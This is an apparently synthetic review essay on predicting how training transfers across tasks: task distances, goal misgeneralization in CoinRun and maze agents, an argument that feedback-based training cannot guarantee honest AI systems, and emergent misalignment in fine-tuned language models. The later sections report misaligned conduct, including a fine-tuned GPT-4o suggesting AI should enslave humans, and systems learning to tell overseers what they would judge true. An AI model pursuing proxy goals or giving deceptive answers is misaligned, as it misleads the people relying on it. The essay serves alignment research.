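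| Tasks (total training steps) | Inputs | Means and covariances of inputs | Distributions of labels | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ten clusters (2,000) | 15.0% | 18.8% | 14.0% | −2.1% |
| Electricity (500) | 21.6% | 21.9% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Pairs of clothing types (500) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (500) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Pairs of face attributes (2,000) | 6.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 6.2 |

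Gradients did better than eight alternative distances in 129 of 144 comparisons across 18 settings. The strongest alternative was the distance between fitted weights, which had lower error than gradients in six of the nine synthetic settings.

Linear models make this an unusually favourable test for gradients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as they do on average in the synthetic tasks, the first gradient step points directly towards the best weights. Comparing first gradients is then almost the same as comparing solutions. This need not be true in a deep network.

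Some of the alternatives were also weak. The distance between label distributions is zero for any two tasks with equally many examples of each class, whatever the classes are. The distance between inputs compares the first example of one task with the first example of another, though the order of examples was often arbitrary. Campagne and colleagues left OTDD and Fisher embeddings out of the comparison, so their results don't show how gradients compare with the strongest distances from the other families.

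A small experiment on language models also suggests that similarity measured inside the model predicts transfer better than surface similarity does. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave a model worked examples of one task, such as writing a word in capitals. They then replaced its activations on those examples with activations from another task and checked whether it performed the other task instead. This differs from transfer between training tasks because the model isn't trained during the experiment. Across 56 ordered pairs of tasks, success had a correlation of −0.05 with surface similarity and 0.31 with the similarity of activations.

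The 56 pairs come from only eight tasks, with ten test inputs per pair, so even the 0.31 is uncertain. The format of the answer seemed to matter more. Activations for writing a word in capitals did not transfer to the same task with a full stop after the word. Transfer was also strongly asymmetric for some pairs. It worked every time from capitals to doubling a number and never in the other direction.

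### What to ask of a reported correlation

When a paper reports that a measure predicts transfer, the first thing to check is how many different sources and targets it tested, since the number of pairs can be misleading. The paper should also report the correlation for each target and how much it varies across random seeds and samples of data. Measuring the true ranking twice with different seeds also helps. If the tau between the two rankings is only 0.5, a measure with a tau of 0.45 may be doing almost as well as possible.

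The measure should beat a fixed ranking of sources that its designers derived from other targets, and it should still work after they remove the one or two best sources. An engineer would also want to know how much accuracy is lost by using the measure's first choice instead of the best source. A low tau matters little if all the sources are about equally good, but even when tau is high, a single ranking mistake can cause a large loss of accuracy.

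Evidence that a measure predicts transfer should come from models similar in size to those it will be used on, and adapted in the same way. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares language models' benchmark scores after pretraining with their scores after fine-tuning. For WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the correlation was −0.31 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.32 for models with 1 billion. For HellaSwag, another such test, it was 0.99 at both sizes. These scores are not task distances, but a distance that predicts transfer in small models could also fail to do so in larger ones.

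Few of the measures in this literature would meet all of these requirements. They can still be useful, because an engineer may need a measure to work in only one narrow setting. For example, a hospital that repeatedly chooses between the same dozen networks for surgical videos doesn't need its measure to work on photographs of aircraft.

In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) tested how well three scores predict transfer to the task of recognizing which stage of an operation each video frame shows. They compared 15 networks on one dataset and 12 on another. LogME had a weighted tau of about 0.83 on both. The H-score's tau ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, depending on the dataset and on how they combined the scores from different parts of it. TransRate's tau was negative throughout.

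LogME's success depended on a few networks that were clearly better than the rest. Removing the top three lowered its tau on the first dataset from 0.84 to 0.24, and also removing the three weakest lowered it to −0.07. On the second dataset, removing only the best network lowered it from 0.83 to 0.36. Finding the clearly better networks may be the whole purpose, but a simpler rule might have found them too, since the best network on the second dataset and two of the best three on the first were all trained on the same large collection of surgical videos.

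The hospital could settle this with its own records. For each past project, it would compare the accuracy of the network LogME recommends with that of the network that did best on average in the other projects. If LogME's choices are usually more accurate, LogME is worth using there, at least until the set of candidate networks changes.

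## Predicting the goals of reinforcement learning agents

The tests in the previous section all tried to predict performance, but researchers have also tried to predict which goal a trained agent will pursue in environments unlike those it trained in. Distances between training and test data predict this poorly, because a few training examples can change the learned goal while hardly changing the distance. Predictions based on an agent's training history and the behaviour of similar agents have worked much better, though so far only in simple mazes.

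### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. The coin is normally at the far right, so running to the end of the level earns the same reward as looking for the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of their study of goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

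Counting collected coins would be a poor way to measure this goal, because an agent that only runs right will often bump into the coin by accident. A better measure is how often the agent reaches the end of the level without the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. To account for accidental collection, the paper compares this result with a baseline agent that always moves right and jumps at random. In one test level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

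Koch and colleagues used this measure to test how often the coin had to be placed randomly in training to change the goal agents learned. They trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and tested all of them with randomly placed coins. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often agents missed it and ran to the end. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a LessWrong post, graphs these results, and adamShimi noted in a comment that, according to the graph, random coins in 2% of training cut these failures to about a third.

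The same commenter noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Their total failures therefore fell by less than their goal failures. He suggested that the agents may have learned that running right was not enough, but not become competent at anything more complicated.

Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and then varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of randomly placed coins. An agent trained only with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

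Inspecting the agent on its training levels might not have revealed the problem. Earlier researchers had studied a CoinRun agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, and found that the coin seemed to raise it. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with a moved coin, the coin generally no longer had this effect. In one attempt they followed from start to finish, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments that this agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one used in the test. Some of the change may therefore come from unfamiliar graphics rather than the coin's position.

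### Why a data distance misses the change

Let P be the original training distribution, with every coin at the end, and Q the test distribution, with random coins. If a share a of the training levels comes from Q, the new training distribution is

P_a = (1 − a) P + a Q.

We can calculate exactly how much closer this is to Q under the 1-Wasserstein distance, the cost of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other. An equivalent definition uses functions f that give each level a number, where the numbers for two levels never differ by more than the distance between the levels:

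W_1(P_a, Q) = max over f of (E_Pa[f] − E_Q[f]).

E_Pa[f] is the average of f over the new training levels, which is (1 − a) E_P[f] + a E_Q[f]. Subtracting E_Q[f] leaves (1 − a)(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]). The factor 1 − a is the same for every f, so

W_1(P_a, Q) = (1 − a) W_1(P, Q).

If the two distributions of levels are pictured as piles of sand, a fraction *a* of the sand is already in the right place and the rest has to travel as far as before. Random coins in 2% of levels therefore reduce the distance by 2%, however much they change the learned goal. This is true for any fixed distance between levels, even one that weights the coin's position far more than anything else. The 2% figure is not exact for OTDD, because its distances between labels also change when the data change.

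For example, suppose we describe each level only by the position of its coin, from 0 at the start to 10 at the end, and the test coins are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If all training coins are at 10, the distance is 5. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels lowers the distance to 4.9, and doing so in 11% lowers it to 4.45. Spreading the training coins evenly over the last fifth of the level, as Shah and colleagues did, gives a distance of 4. An engineer who saw a distance of 4.9 or 4 would have little reason to expect the agent to learn a different goal than it would at 5.

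The toy tasks show the same effect. If we replace 2% of Task 1 with examples from Task 3, the distance between the two tasks' inputs falls only from 1 to 0.98. But the new examples include the input 2 with the label "no", which makes up 0.5% of the mixed data. This rules out every threshold between 1 and 2, the only thresholds that fit Task 1 but fail on Task 3. A learner that fits all the mixed data therefore gets everything right on Task 3, so the largest possible loss in accuracy falls from 25 percentage points to 0.

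Several other measures change by the same factor. With a fixed network and policy, the gap between a layer's average activations in training and testing shrinks in exact proportion to 1 − a, as does the difference between the average gradients. Reward distances have a related weakness, as in the earlier example of the cheese and the corner.

The KL divergence does change greatly. If testing includes levels that could never occur in training, the divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is infinite. If a share a of the training levels comes from the test distribution, the divergence is at most log(1/a), or 3.9 for a share of 2%. But it would change just as much for a new wall colour that has no effect on the agent's goal, because it measures whether training covers the test levels, regardless of which differences between levels matter.

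The share also doesn't reflect the amount of training. Two percent of 200 million steps is about 4 million steps, which may be enough to learn a coin's value. Two percent of a short training run might have no effect, although the distance would be the same.

### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

A more useful quantity is the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this share to define a proxy-distinguishing shift. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The most worrying case is an α close to 0 with a β close to 1.

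They prove that ordinary training can then produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the highest possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner as directly as possible loses nothing in the other 99% of mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same mouse may lose more than 0.5 on average. In general, such a policy can exist whenever α is no larger than the training tolerance, and its loss in deployment can exceed βC.

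The theorem gives only the conditions under which the wrong goal is possible. It doesn't predict that training will find this policy, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out the learner's preferences.

An alternative is to minimize the largest regret over all possible mazes. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle behave optimally in every maze, so the minimum is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in any maze, including one with the cheese far from the corner. This guarantee does not depend on α, but it assumes that the designer can train in distinguishing mazes and that the reward is correct there.

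To test these results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed for agents to learn the intended goal under domain randomization, the standard method of training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution.

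| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | 10% |

The required share differs by a factor of ten between environments, which would correspond to a reduction in the Wasserstein distance of 1% in one environment and 10% in the others. CoinRun agents improved greatly at 2%, so no single threshold for the share or the distance would separate the agents with the intended goal from the rest. The change was also gradual in Cheese in the Corner, where the agents sought the cheese only in some positions, and the range of those positions grew with the share of distinguishing levels.

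Training methods that approximately minimize regret needed fewer distinguishing levels. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels on which the current agent seems to have high regret, and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to these levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so both methods tend to select such levels more often than they occur in the original distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, every method of this kind produced the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up only 1% of the original distribution.

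The result also depended on how the method estimated regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return for every level exactly, ACCEL was highly robust in all three environments, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. In practice, researchers usually have to estimate the best return from the agent's best attempt so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and the method underestimates how much better the agent could do.

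These methods also failed if no distinguishing levels occurred in training, unless ACCEL's changes could create some. The comparison between methods raises another problem for task distances, since different training methods led agents to learn different goals even when they had the same starting training distribution and the same test distribution. A distance computed from the levels each method selected would reflect part of the difference, but those levels are known only once training is under way.

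### The goals of 298 maze agents

Brown and Young tried to predict agents' goals from their whole training history. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape. Training used 12 goal objects, which combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for 3 million more. Using every first goal and eight possible second goals gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that gave no reward, in at least one stage.

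Each test maze contained two objects, and nothing in training specified which one an agent should choose. Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

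They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. An agent might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, in which case no ranking of objects would describe it. They therefore gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, where the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for example, gives a probability of 76%. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of those pairs. The agents therefore had largely coherent preferences between objects, including objects they had never trained on.

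Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although pursuing them earned no reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.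 Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

Two agents whose training ended on the same goal can go to different objects in the same test maze. The distance between the last training task and the test maze is the same for both agents, so it cannot predict this difference.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

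1. Describe each object by a list φ that has a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere.
2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw. Here w is the list of ten numbers that training changes, and S is a table that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects another.
3. For the first training stage, calculate the probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v) of reaching the goal instead of reaching nothing. Change w in small steps that increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The entropy term stops the value from growing without limit, so it settles at 1/τ. If there is a distractor, p also takes its value into account.
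4. If there is another stage, continue from the current w with the new goal.
5. In a test maze with objects a and b, predict the three outcomes (a, b or neither) in the proportions e^v_a, e^v_b and 1.

The table S, the number τ and the starting value of w are the same for all agents. Together they contain 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young set to make the predicted choices match the observed choices as closely as possible.

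The method implies a similarity between objects, k(A, B) = φ_A · SSᵀφ_B. If w starts at 0 and training continues until the goal's value settles, another object A gets the following share of the value of the goal G:

k(A, G) / k(G, G).

For example, suppose every shape has a weight of 2 in S, every colour has a weight of 1, and features don't affect each other. Each weight is squared in the similarity, because a feature with a larger weight changes faster in training and also adds more to an object's value. A shared shape therefore adds 4 to the similarity and a shared colour adds 1, so the similarity of a red cross to itself is 5. A black cross shares only its shape, so it gets 4/5 = 0.8 of the red cross's value. A red ring shares only its colour and gets 1/5 = 0.2, while a blue ring shares neither and gets 0.

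Now suppose the agent in the example trains on a red ring after the red cross, and each stage of training raises the value of the goal to 1. After the first stage, red is worth 0.2 and the cross shape 0.8. The red ring therefore starts with a value of 0.2, and training adds another 0.8. One fifth of this increase (0.16) goes to red and the rest (0.64) to the ring shape.

| Value of the feature | Red cross only | Red ring only | Red cross, then red ring |
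|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Cross shape | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ring shape | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The last column has the same pattern as the experiments. The preference for crosses persists, the shared colour is worth more, and the ring shape is worth less than it would be without the first stage. Although this agent trained last on a ring, it prefers a black cross (0.8) to a black ring (0.64).

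Features do affect each other in the table that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents. With their numbers in the formula, training on a red cross passes 0.69 of its value to a black cross and 0.25 to a red ring. A blue ring gets −0.13, so training would make the agent slightly less likely to pursue it. The shares are asymmetric because each depends on the similarity of the training goal to itself. Training on a black cross passes 0.88 of its value to a red cross, compared with 0.69 in the other direction. Black is such a weak feature that an agent trained on a black cross learns mainly to pursue crosses.

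Brown and Young obtained this similarity by training agents, observing their choices, and finding the numbers that best explained those choices. In contrast, one can compute the distances in the earlier sections from datasets, gradients or rewards before observing the outcome. The similarity may predict the behaviour of further agents, but only after the experiments have been run. Adding a purple star to the mazes would require new observations, because the table has no entries for purple or for stars.

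### Tests on unseen kinds of training

Brown and Young tested the method on agents left out of the fit. In one test, they held out a random quarter of all the training histories. In another, they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. In a third, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them. The table shows the average KL divergence between observed and predicted choices, so lower numbers are better.

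| Method | Random quarter left out | From one stage to two | From no distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The test from one stage to two was the most demanding because the method had no examples of how a second goal interacts with a first. Its error was still about half that of giving every outcome the same probability. Using only the last stage made the predictions much worse in every test, which confirms that earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages only slightly increased the average error, although order can have a large effect when two goals share a feature.

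When fitted to all the data, the method correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only how often the agent reached one object relative to the other, leaving out attempts in which it reached neither. Some of the method's success therefore comes from predicting when an agent will go to either object. The method's error on all the data was 0.151. Using a separate score for every object and every agent, derived from the observed choices, would have lowered the error to 0.092. The difference between the two errors is how much the method could still improve under the same model of choice.

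Equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat. If most agents tend to choose crosses, one fixed ranking of objects for every agent might predict many of the choices, just as a fixed ranking of networks outperformed the transferability scores. Brown and Young did not include such a ranking in their comparison. The version that uses only the last stage failed, which suggests that a fixed ranking would not be enough, since early training clearly affects the choices. But including one would have shown more directly how much of the accuracy comes from knowing an agent's history.

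Brown and Young also list limits of their study. They used only convolutional networks, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. They trained each agent with a single random seed, although they argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for this. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. That suits objects made from a colour and a shape, but it may fail for goals that depend on combinations of features. An agent that seeks red crosses and blue rings but avoids blue crosses and red rings would violate this assumption.

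### When two goals earn the same reward

If two goals earn equal reward throughout training, the training task alone does not determine which one the agent learns. Philosophers call this kind of problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one answer.

Koch and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment, and observing the agent in other environments can rule some of them out. In goal misgeneralization, the agent lacks the information to tell which goal is intended, since its training levels fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end". Levels with the coin elsewhere provide that information.

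That remedy is not always available. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) considers AI systems that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. The aim is an honest system, one that accurately reports what it believes.

1. Developers can reward an answer only on the basis of what they can observe.
2. Suppose that their judgements are correct throughout training. A system that reports its beliefs and a system that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true then earn the same reward.
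3. If the training method depends only on behaviour and treats all equally capable systems alike, it has no reason to favour the honest one.
4. It may therefore produce either system, and the two give different answers whenever the developers' judgement would be wrong.

One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose the developers check its answers against the same measurements, and the wind gauge later jams at zero. An honest system that knows about the jam would estimate the wind from the other instruments, but a system that has learned to match the developers' judgement would answer that there is no wind. Training would not have distinguished the two systems, because the gauge was working then.

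Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Task distances have the same limit, as with the two mice that learned different goals in the same mazes.

### Measuring the learner's biases

This argument rules out certainty, but an engineer may need only a good forecast. Learners rarely choose at random between the goals that fit their rewards. In Brown and Young's single-stage experiments without distractors, the rewards did not determine whether an agent should pursue colour or shape, yet the agents' choices were regular enough to predict. Brown and Young's fitted table effectively measures the learner's biases, the tendencies that make it learn some goals more readily than others.

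Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy goal more readily if it is simpler than the intended goal, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict from what the agent observes. They think the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level because running right is a simple policy. They offer the same explanation for an agent that always went to the corner of a maze where the cheese had been during training. As adamShimi objected, finding the way to a corner of a maze is much more complicated than running right, so simplicity may explain the two results to different degrees. He also suggested that the difference in simplicity between the proxy and the intended goal might determine how many well-chosen examples it takes to correct the agent. That would be testable, but these experiments don't measure how simple a goal is.

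A bias found in one setting may not hold in another. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, which matched the original gem's colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so neither can explain the difference. The objects may explain it, since Brown and Young's agent trained on a red diamond also preferred colour to shape. The networks' exact designs and the way the mazes were drawn also differed. A forecast for the yellow gem based on the general rule that convolutional networks prefer shape would have been wrong.

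An engineer therefore has to measure biases in conditions close to those of the forecast, using environments in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Adding some of these environments to training may be simpler than predicting what happens without them. In CoinRun, making them a few percent of the training environments had a large effect. A forecast is more valuable when there are too many possible training histories to test them all. For example, Brown and Young used agents trained in one stage to make predictions about agents trained in two.

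Neither approach is easy to apply to the systems that Friedl and colleagues describe. To measure whether a system tends towards honesty or towards matching its developers' judgement, testers need questions that the developers would get wrong but that the testers can answer correctly. They could create such questions by hiding information from the people who judge the answers, for example by jamming a wind gauge. They would then have to assume that the system has the same bias on questions that nobody can check.

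## Predicting how fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of flawed data starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. Distances between datasets are poorly suited to predicting such changes. The most successful method so far has an AI model read the training data and combines the model's ratings with results from earlier fine-tuning runs.

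### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, summarizes the main results. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

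Models did not become misaligned when trained on a second, educational dataset, in which the user explained that the insecure code was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the two datasets pair identical answers with different requests. Training on secure code did not make models misaligned either.

Betley and colleagues surveyed some experts before publishing this result. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the responses showed that it was highly unexpected.

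The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the model's answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Why distances between datasets fail here

Let A be the insecure code, B the educational version and Q the unrelated questions. If d is a metric, the triangle inequality gives

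|d(A, Q) − d(B, Q)| ≤ d(A, B).

Suppose two code datasets, A and B, are 0.1 apart and A is 5 away from the questions. B must then be between 4.9 and 5.1 away from the questions, so these distances give an engineer almost no reason to expect a model to behave differently after training on A than after training on B. The same is true of any metric that places the two datasets close together, including the Wasserstein distance and OTDD.

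A metric could separate the two datasets only by giving heavy weight to a few words about the code's purpose. One could design such a metric after seeing the results, but the outcome for the next pair of datasets might depend on a different detail. The distance of 5 would also be misleading, because training on code changed the answers about philosophy even though the two have little in common on the surface.

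The outcome also varies when the data stay the same. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They called a model misaligned if training on insecure code made its answers significantly worse than training on secure code did. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this condition with both random seeds. Llama-3.1-70B met it with one seed (a difference of 2.06 points on a ten-point scale) but not with the other (0.99 points).

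The amount of training mattered as well. After eight of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code, but it did not become significantly misaligned until later in training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned one model on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. Runs with a lower final training loss had worse alignment scores, with a correlation of up to 0.84. A distance between datasets is the same for every seed, schedule and number of steps, so it cannot predict any of these differences.

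### A goal, a persona or an artefact

Researchers disagree about what changes inside these models. Harmful answers to a fifth of some selected questions are weak evidence that a model has a goal, because a model with a goal would have to act on it competently across situations.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had increased, so little can be inferred from a single rate about what a model pursues, if it pursues anything. The rate also depends on which model judges the answers and on the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

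A popular explanation is that the model adopts a persona. It learns to imitate many kinds of characters while learning to predict text, and fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens a malicious one. A related explanation is based on the intent the data imply. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who inserts them for a class probably isn't, which would explain why the educational framing matters.

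Giordani proposes instead that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the model returns to how it behaved before that training. He compared a Qwen base model, its instruction-tuned version, and that version after further training on insecure code. The base model and the model trained on insecure code gave a harmful answer similar probabilities, both much higher than the instruction-tuned model did.

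In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that misaligned models return to their pretrained state. Across questions, the misaligned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the pretrained model's. The scores differed in both directions, and by more than they would if the models had simply returned to their earlier state. On one version of a question about making money quickly, the pretrained model scored 96 out of 100 for harmlessness and the misaligned one 74. On a question from a user who was tired of her husband, the pretrained model scored 68 and the misaligned one 94.

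Others think researchers have overstated the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein describe it as an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. But incoherent answers do not seem to explain the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used newer datasets to train small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models.

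Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other. A forecast does not require settling the dispute, but each explanation suggests measuring something different. If the persona account is right, one should measure how strongly the data express a character, though the number of training steps may matter more if overtraining is the cause.

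### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure how strongly text expresses a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one.

1. Write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as sycophancy, and another that suppresses it.
2. Generate answers with both prompts, and keep those that a judge model rates as coherent and as showing the intended behaviour.
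3. Average one layer's activations over each set of answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector v.

To use the vector on training data, one measures how far the activations on each training answer lie along v, and subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The average over the dataset is the projection difference:

ΔP = (1/n) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, y′_i)] · v / |v|.

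Here a gives the average activations, x_i is a prompt, y_i is the training answer and y′_i is the model's own answer. If the training answers average 3 along the direction for sycophancy and the model's own answers average 1, the projection difference is 2, so training would presumably make the model more sycophantic. The subtraction matters because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer. Unlike the distances between datasets, this measure depends on the model and on a particular trait.

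A developer can measure how far training data lie along a trait vector before fine-tuning, provided that the model already represents the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that in OLMo-3-7B, vectors for traits such as malice and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activations still made it express the traits more strongly. But the early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so the two might rank training data differently. The experiment also shows only that adding a vector influences behaviour, which doesn't establish that training on data far along the vector will move the model in that direction.

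Averaging also means that a few flawed examples among many ordinary ones hardly change the projection difference. The same dilution made the Wasserstein distance uninformative in CoinRun.

### Simulating training with average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a forecast that uses average activations and doesn't require choosing a trait direction first. They ran each training example through the model before fine-tuning, recorded the activations at the example's last word or word fragment, and averaged them over the dataset. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The added activations should shift the model's behaviour in the same direction as fine-tuning on the data would.

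The table shows some results for Qwen3-14B. In the first four rows, the training data looked unrelated to a certain animal, place or politician, and the outcome is how often the model named it as its favourite. In the last two rows, the outcome is how often the model gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them.

| Training data | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
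| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |

The forecasts were close for the panda and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge the data both detected nothing, so even a rough forecast is an improvement. However, Wang and colleagues reported the best result over a range of multiples. A forecaster who had to choose the multiple in advance might do worse, because the forecast for Reagan fell to between 0% and 12% at a multiple of 3.

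The forecasts for the secure and insecure code datasets were almost the same. That was not a serious error in this experiment, since secure code made the model slightly less safe than insecure code did. But this result also means the experiment did not reproduce the contrast that defines emergent misalignment, so it can't show whether the method would predict that contrast.

### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

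As explained in the section on gradients, a training step on one example also lowers the loss on another if their gradients have a positive inner product. Comparing gradients could therefore reveal a connection between insecure code and harmful answers that isn't apparent from the wording of the examples.

Giordani computed gradients for the insecure and educational datasets on a Qwen model that had not yet been trained on either. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. The two datasets have identical answers, so this difference must come from how the requests are framed. Comparing the answers alone would not reveal it.

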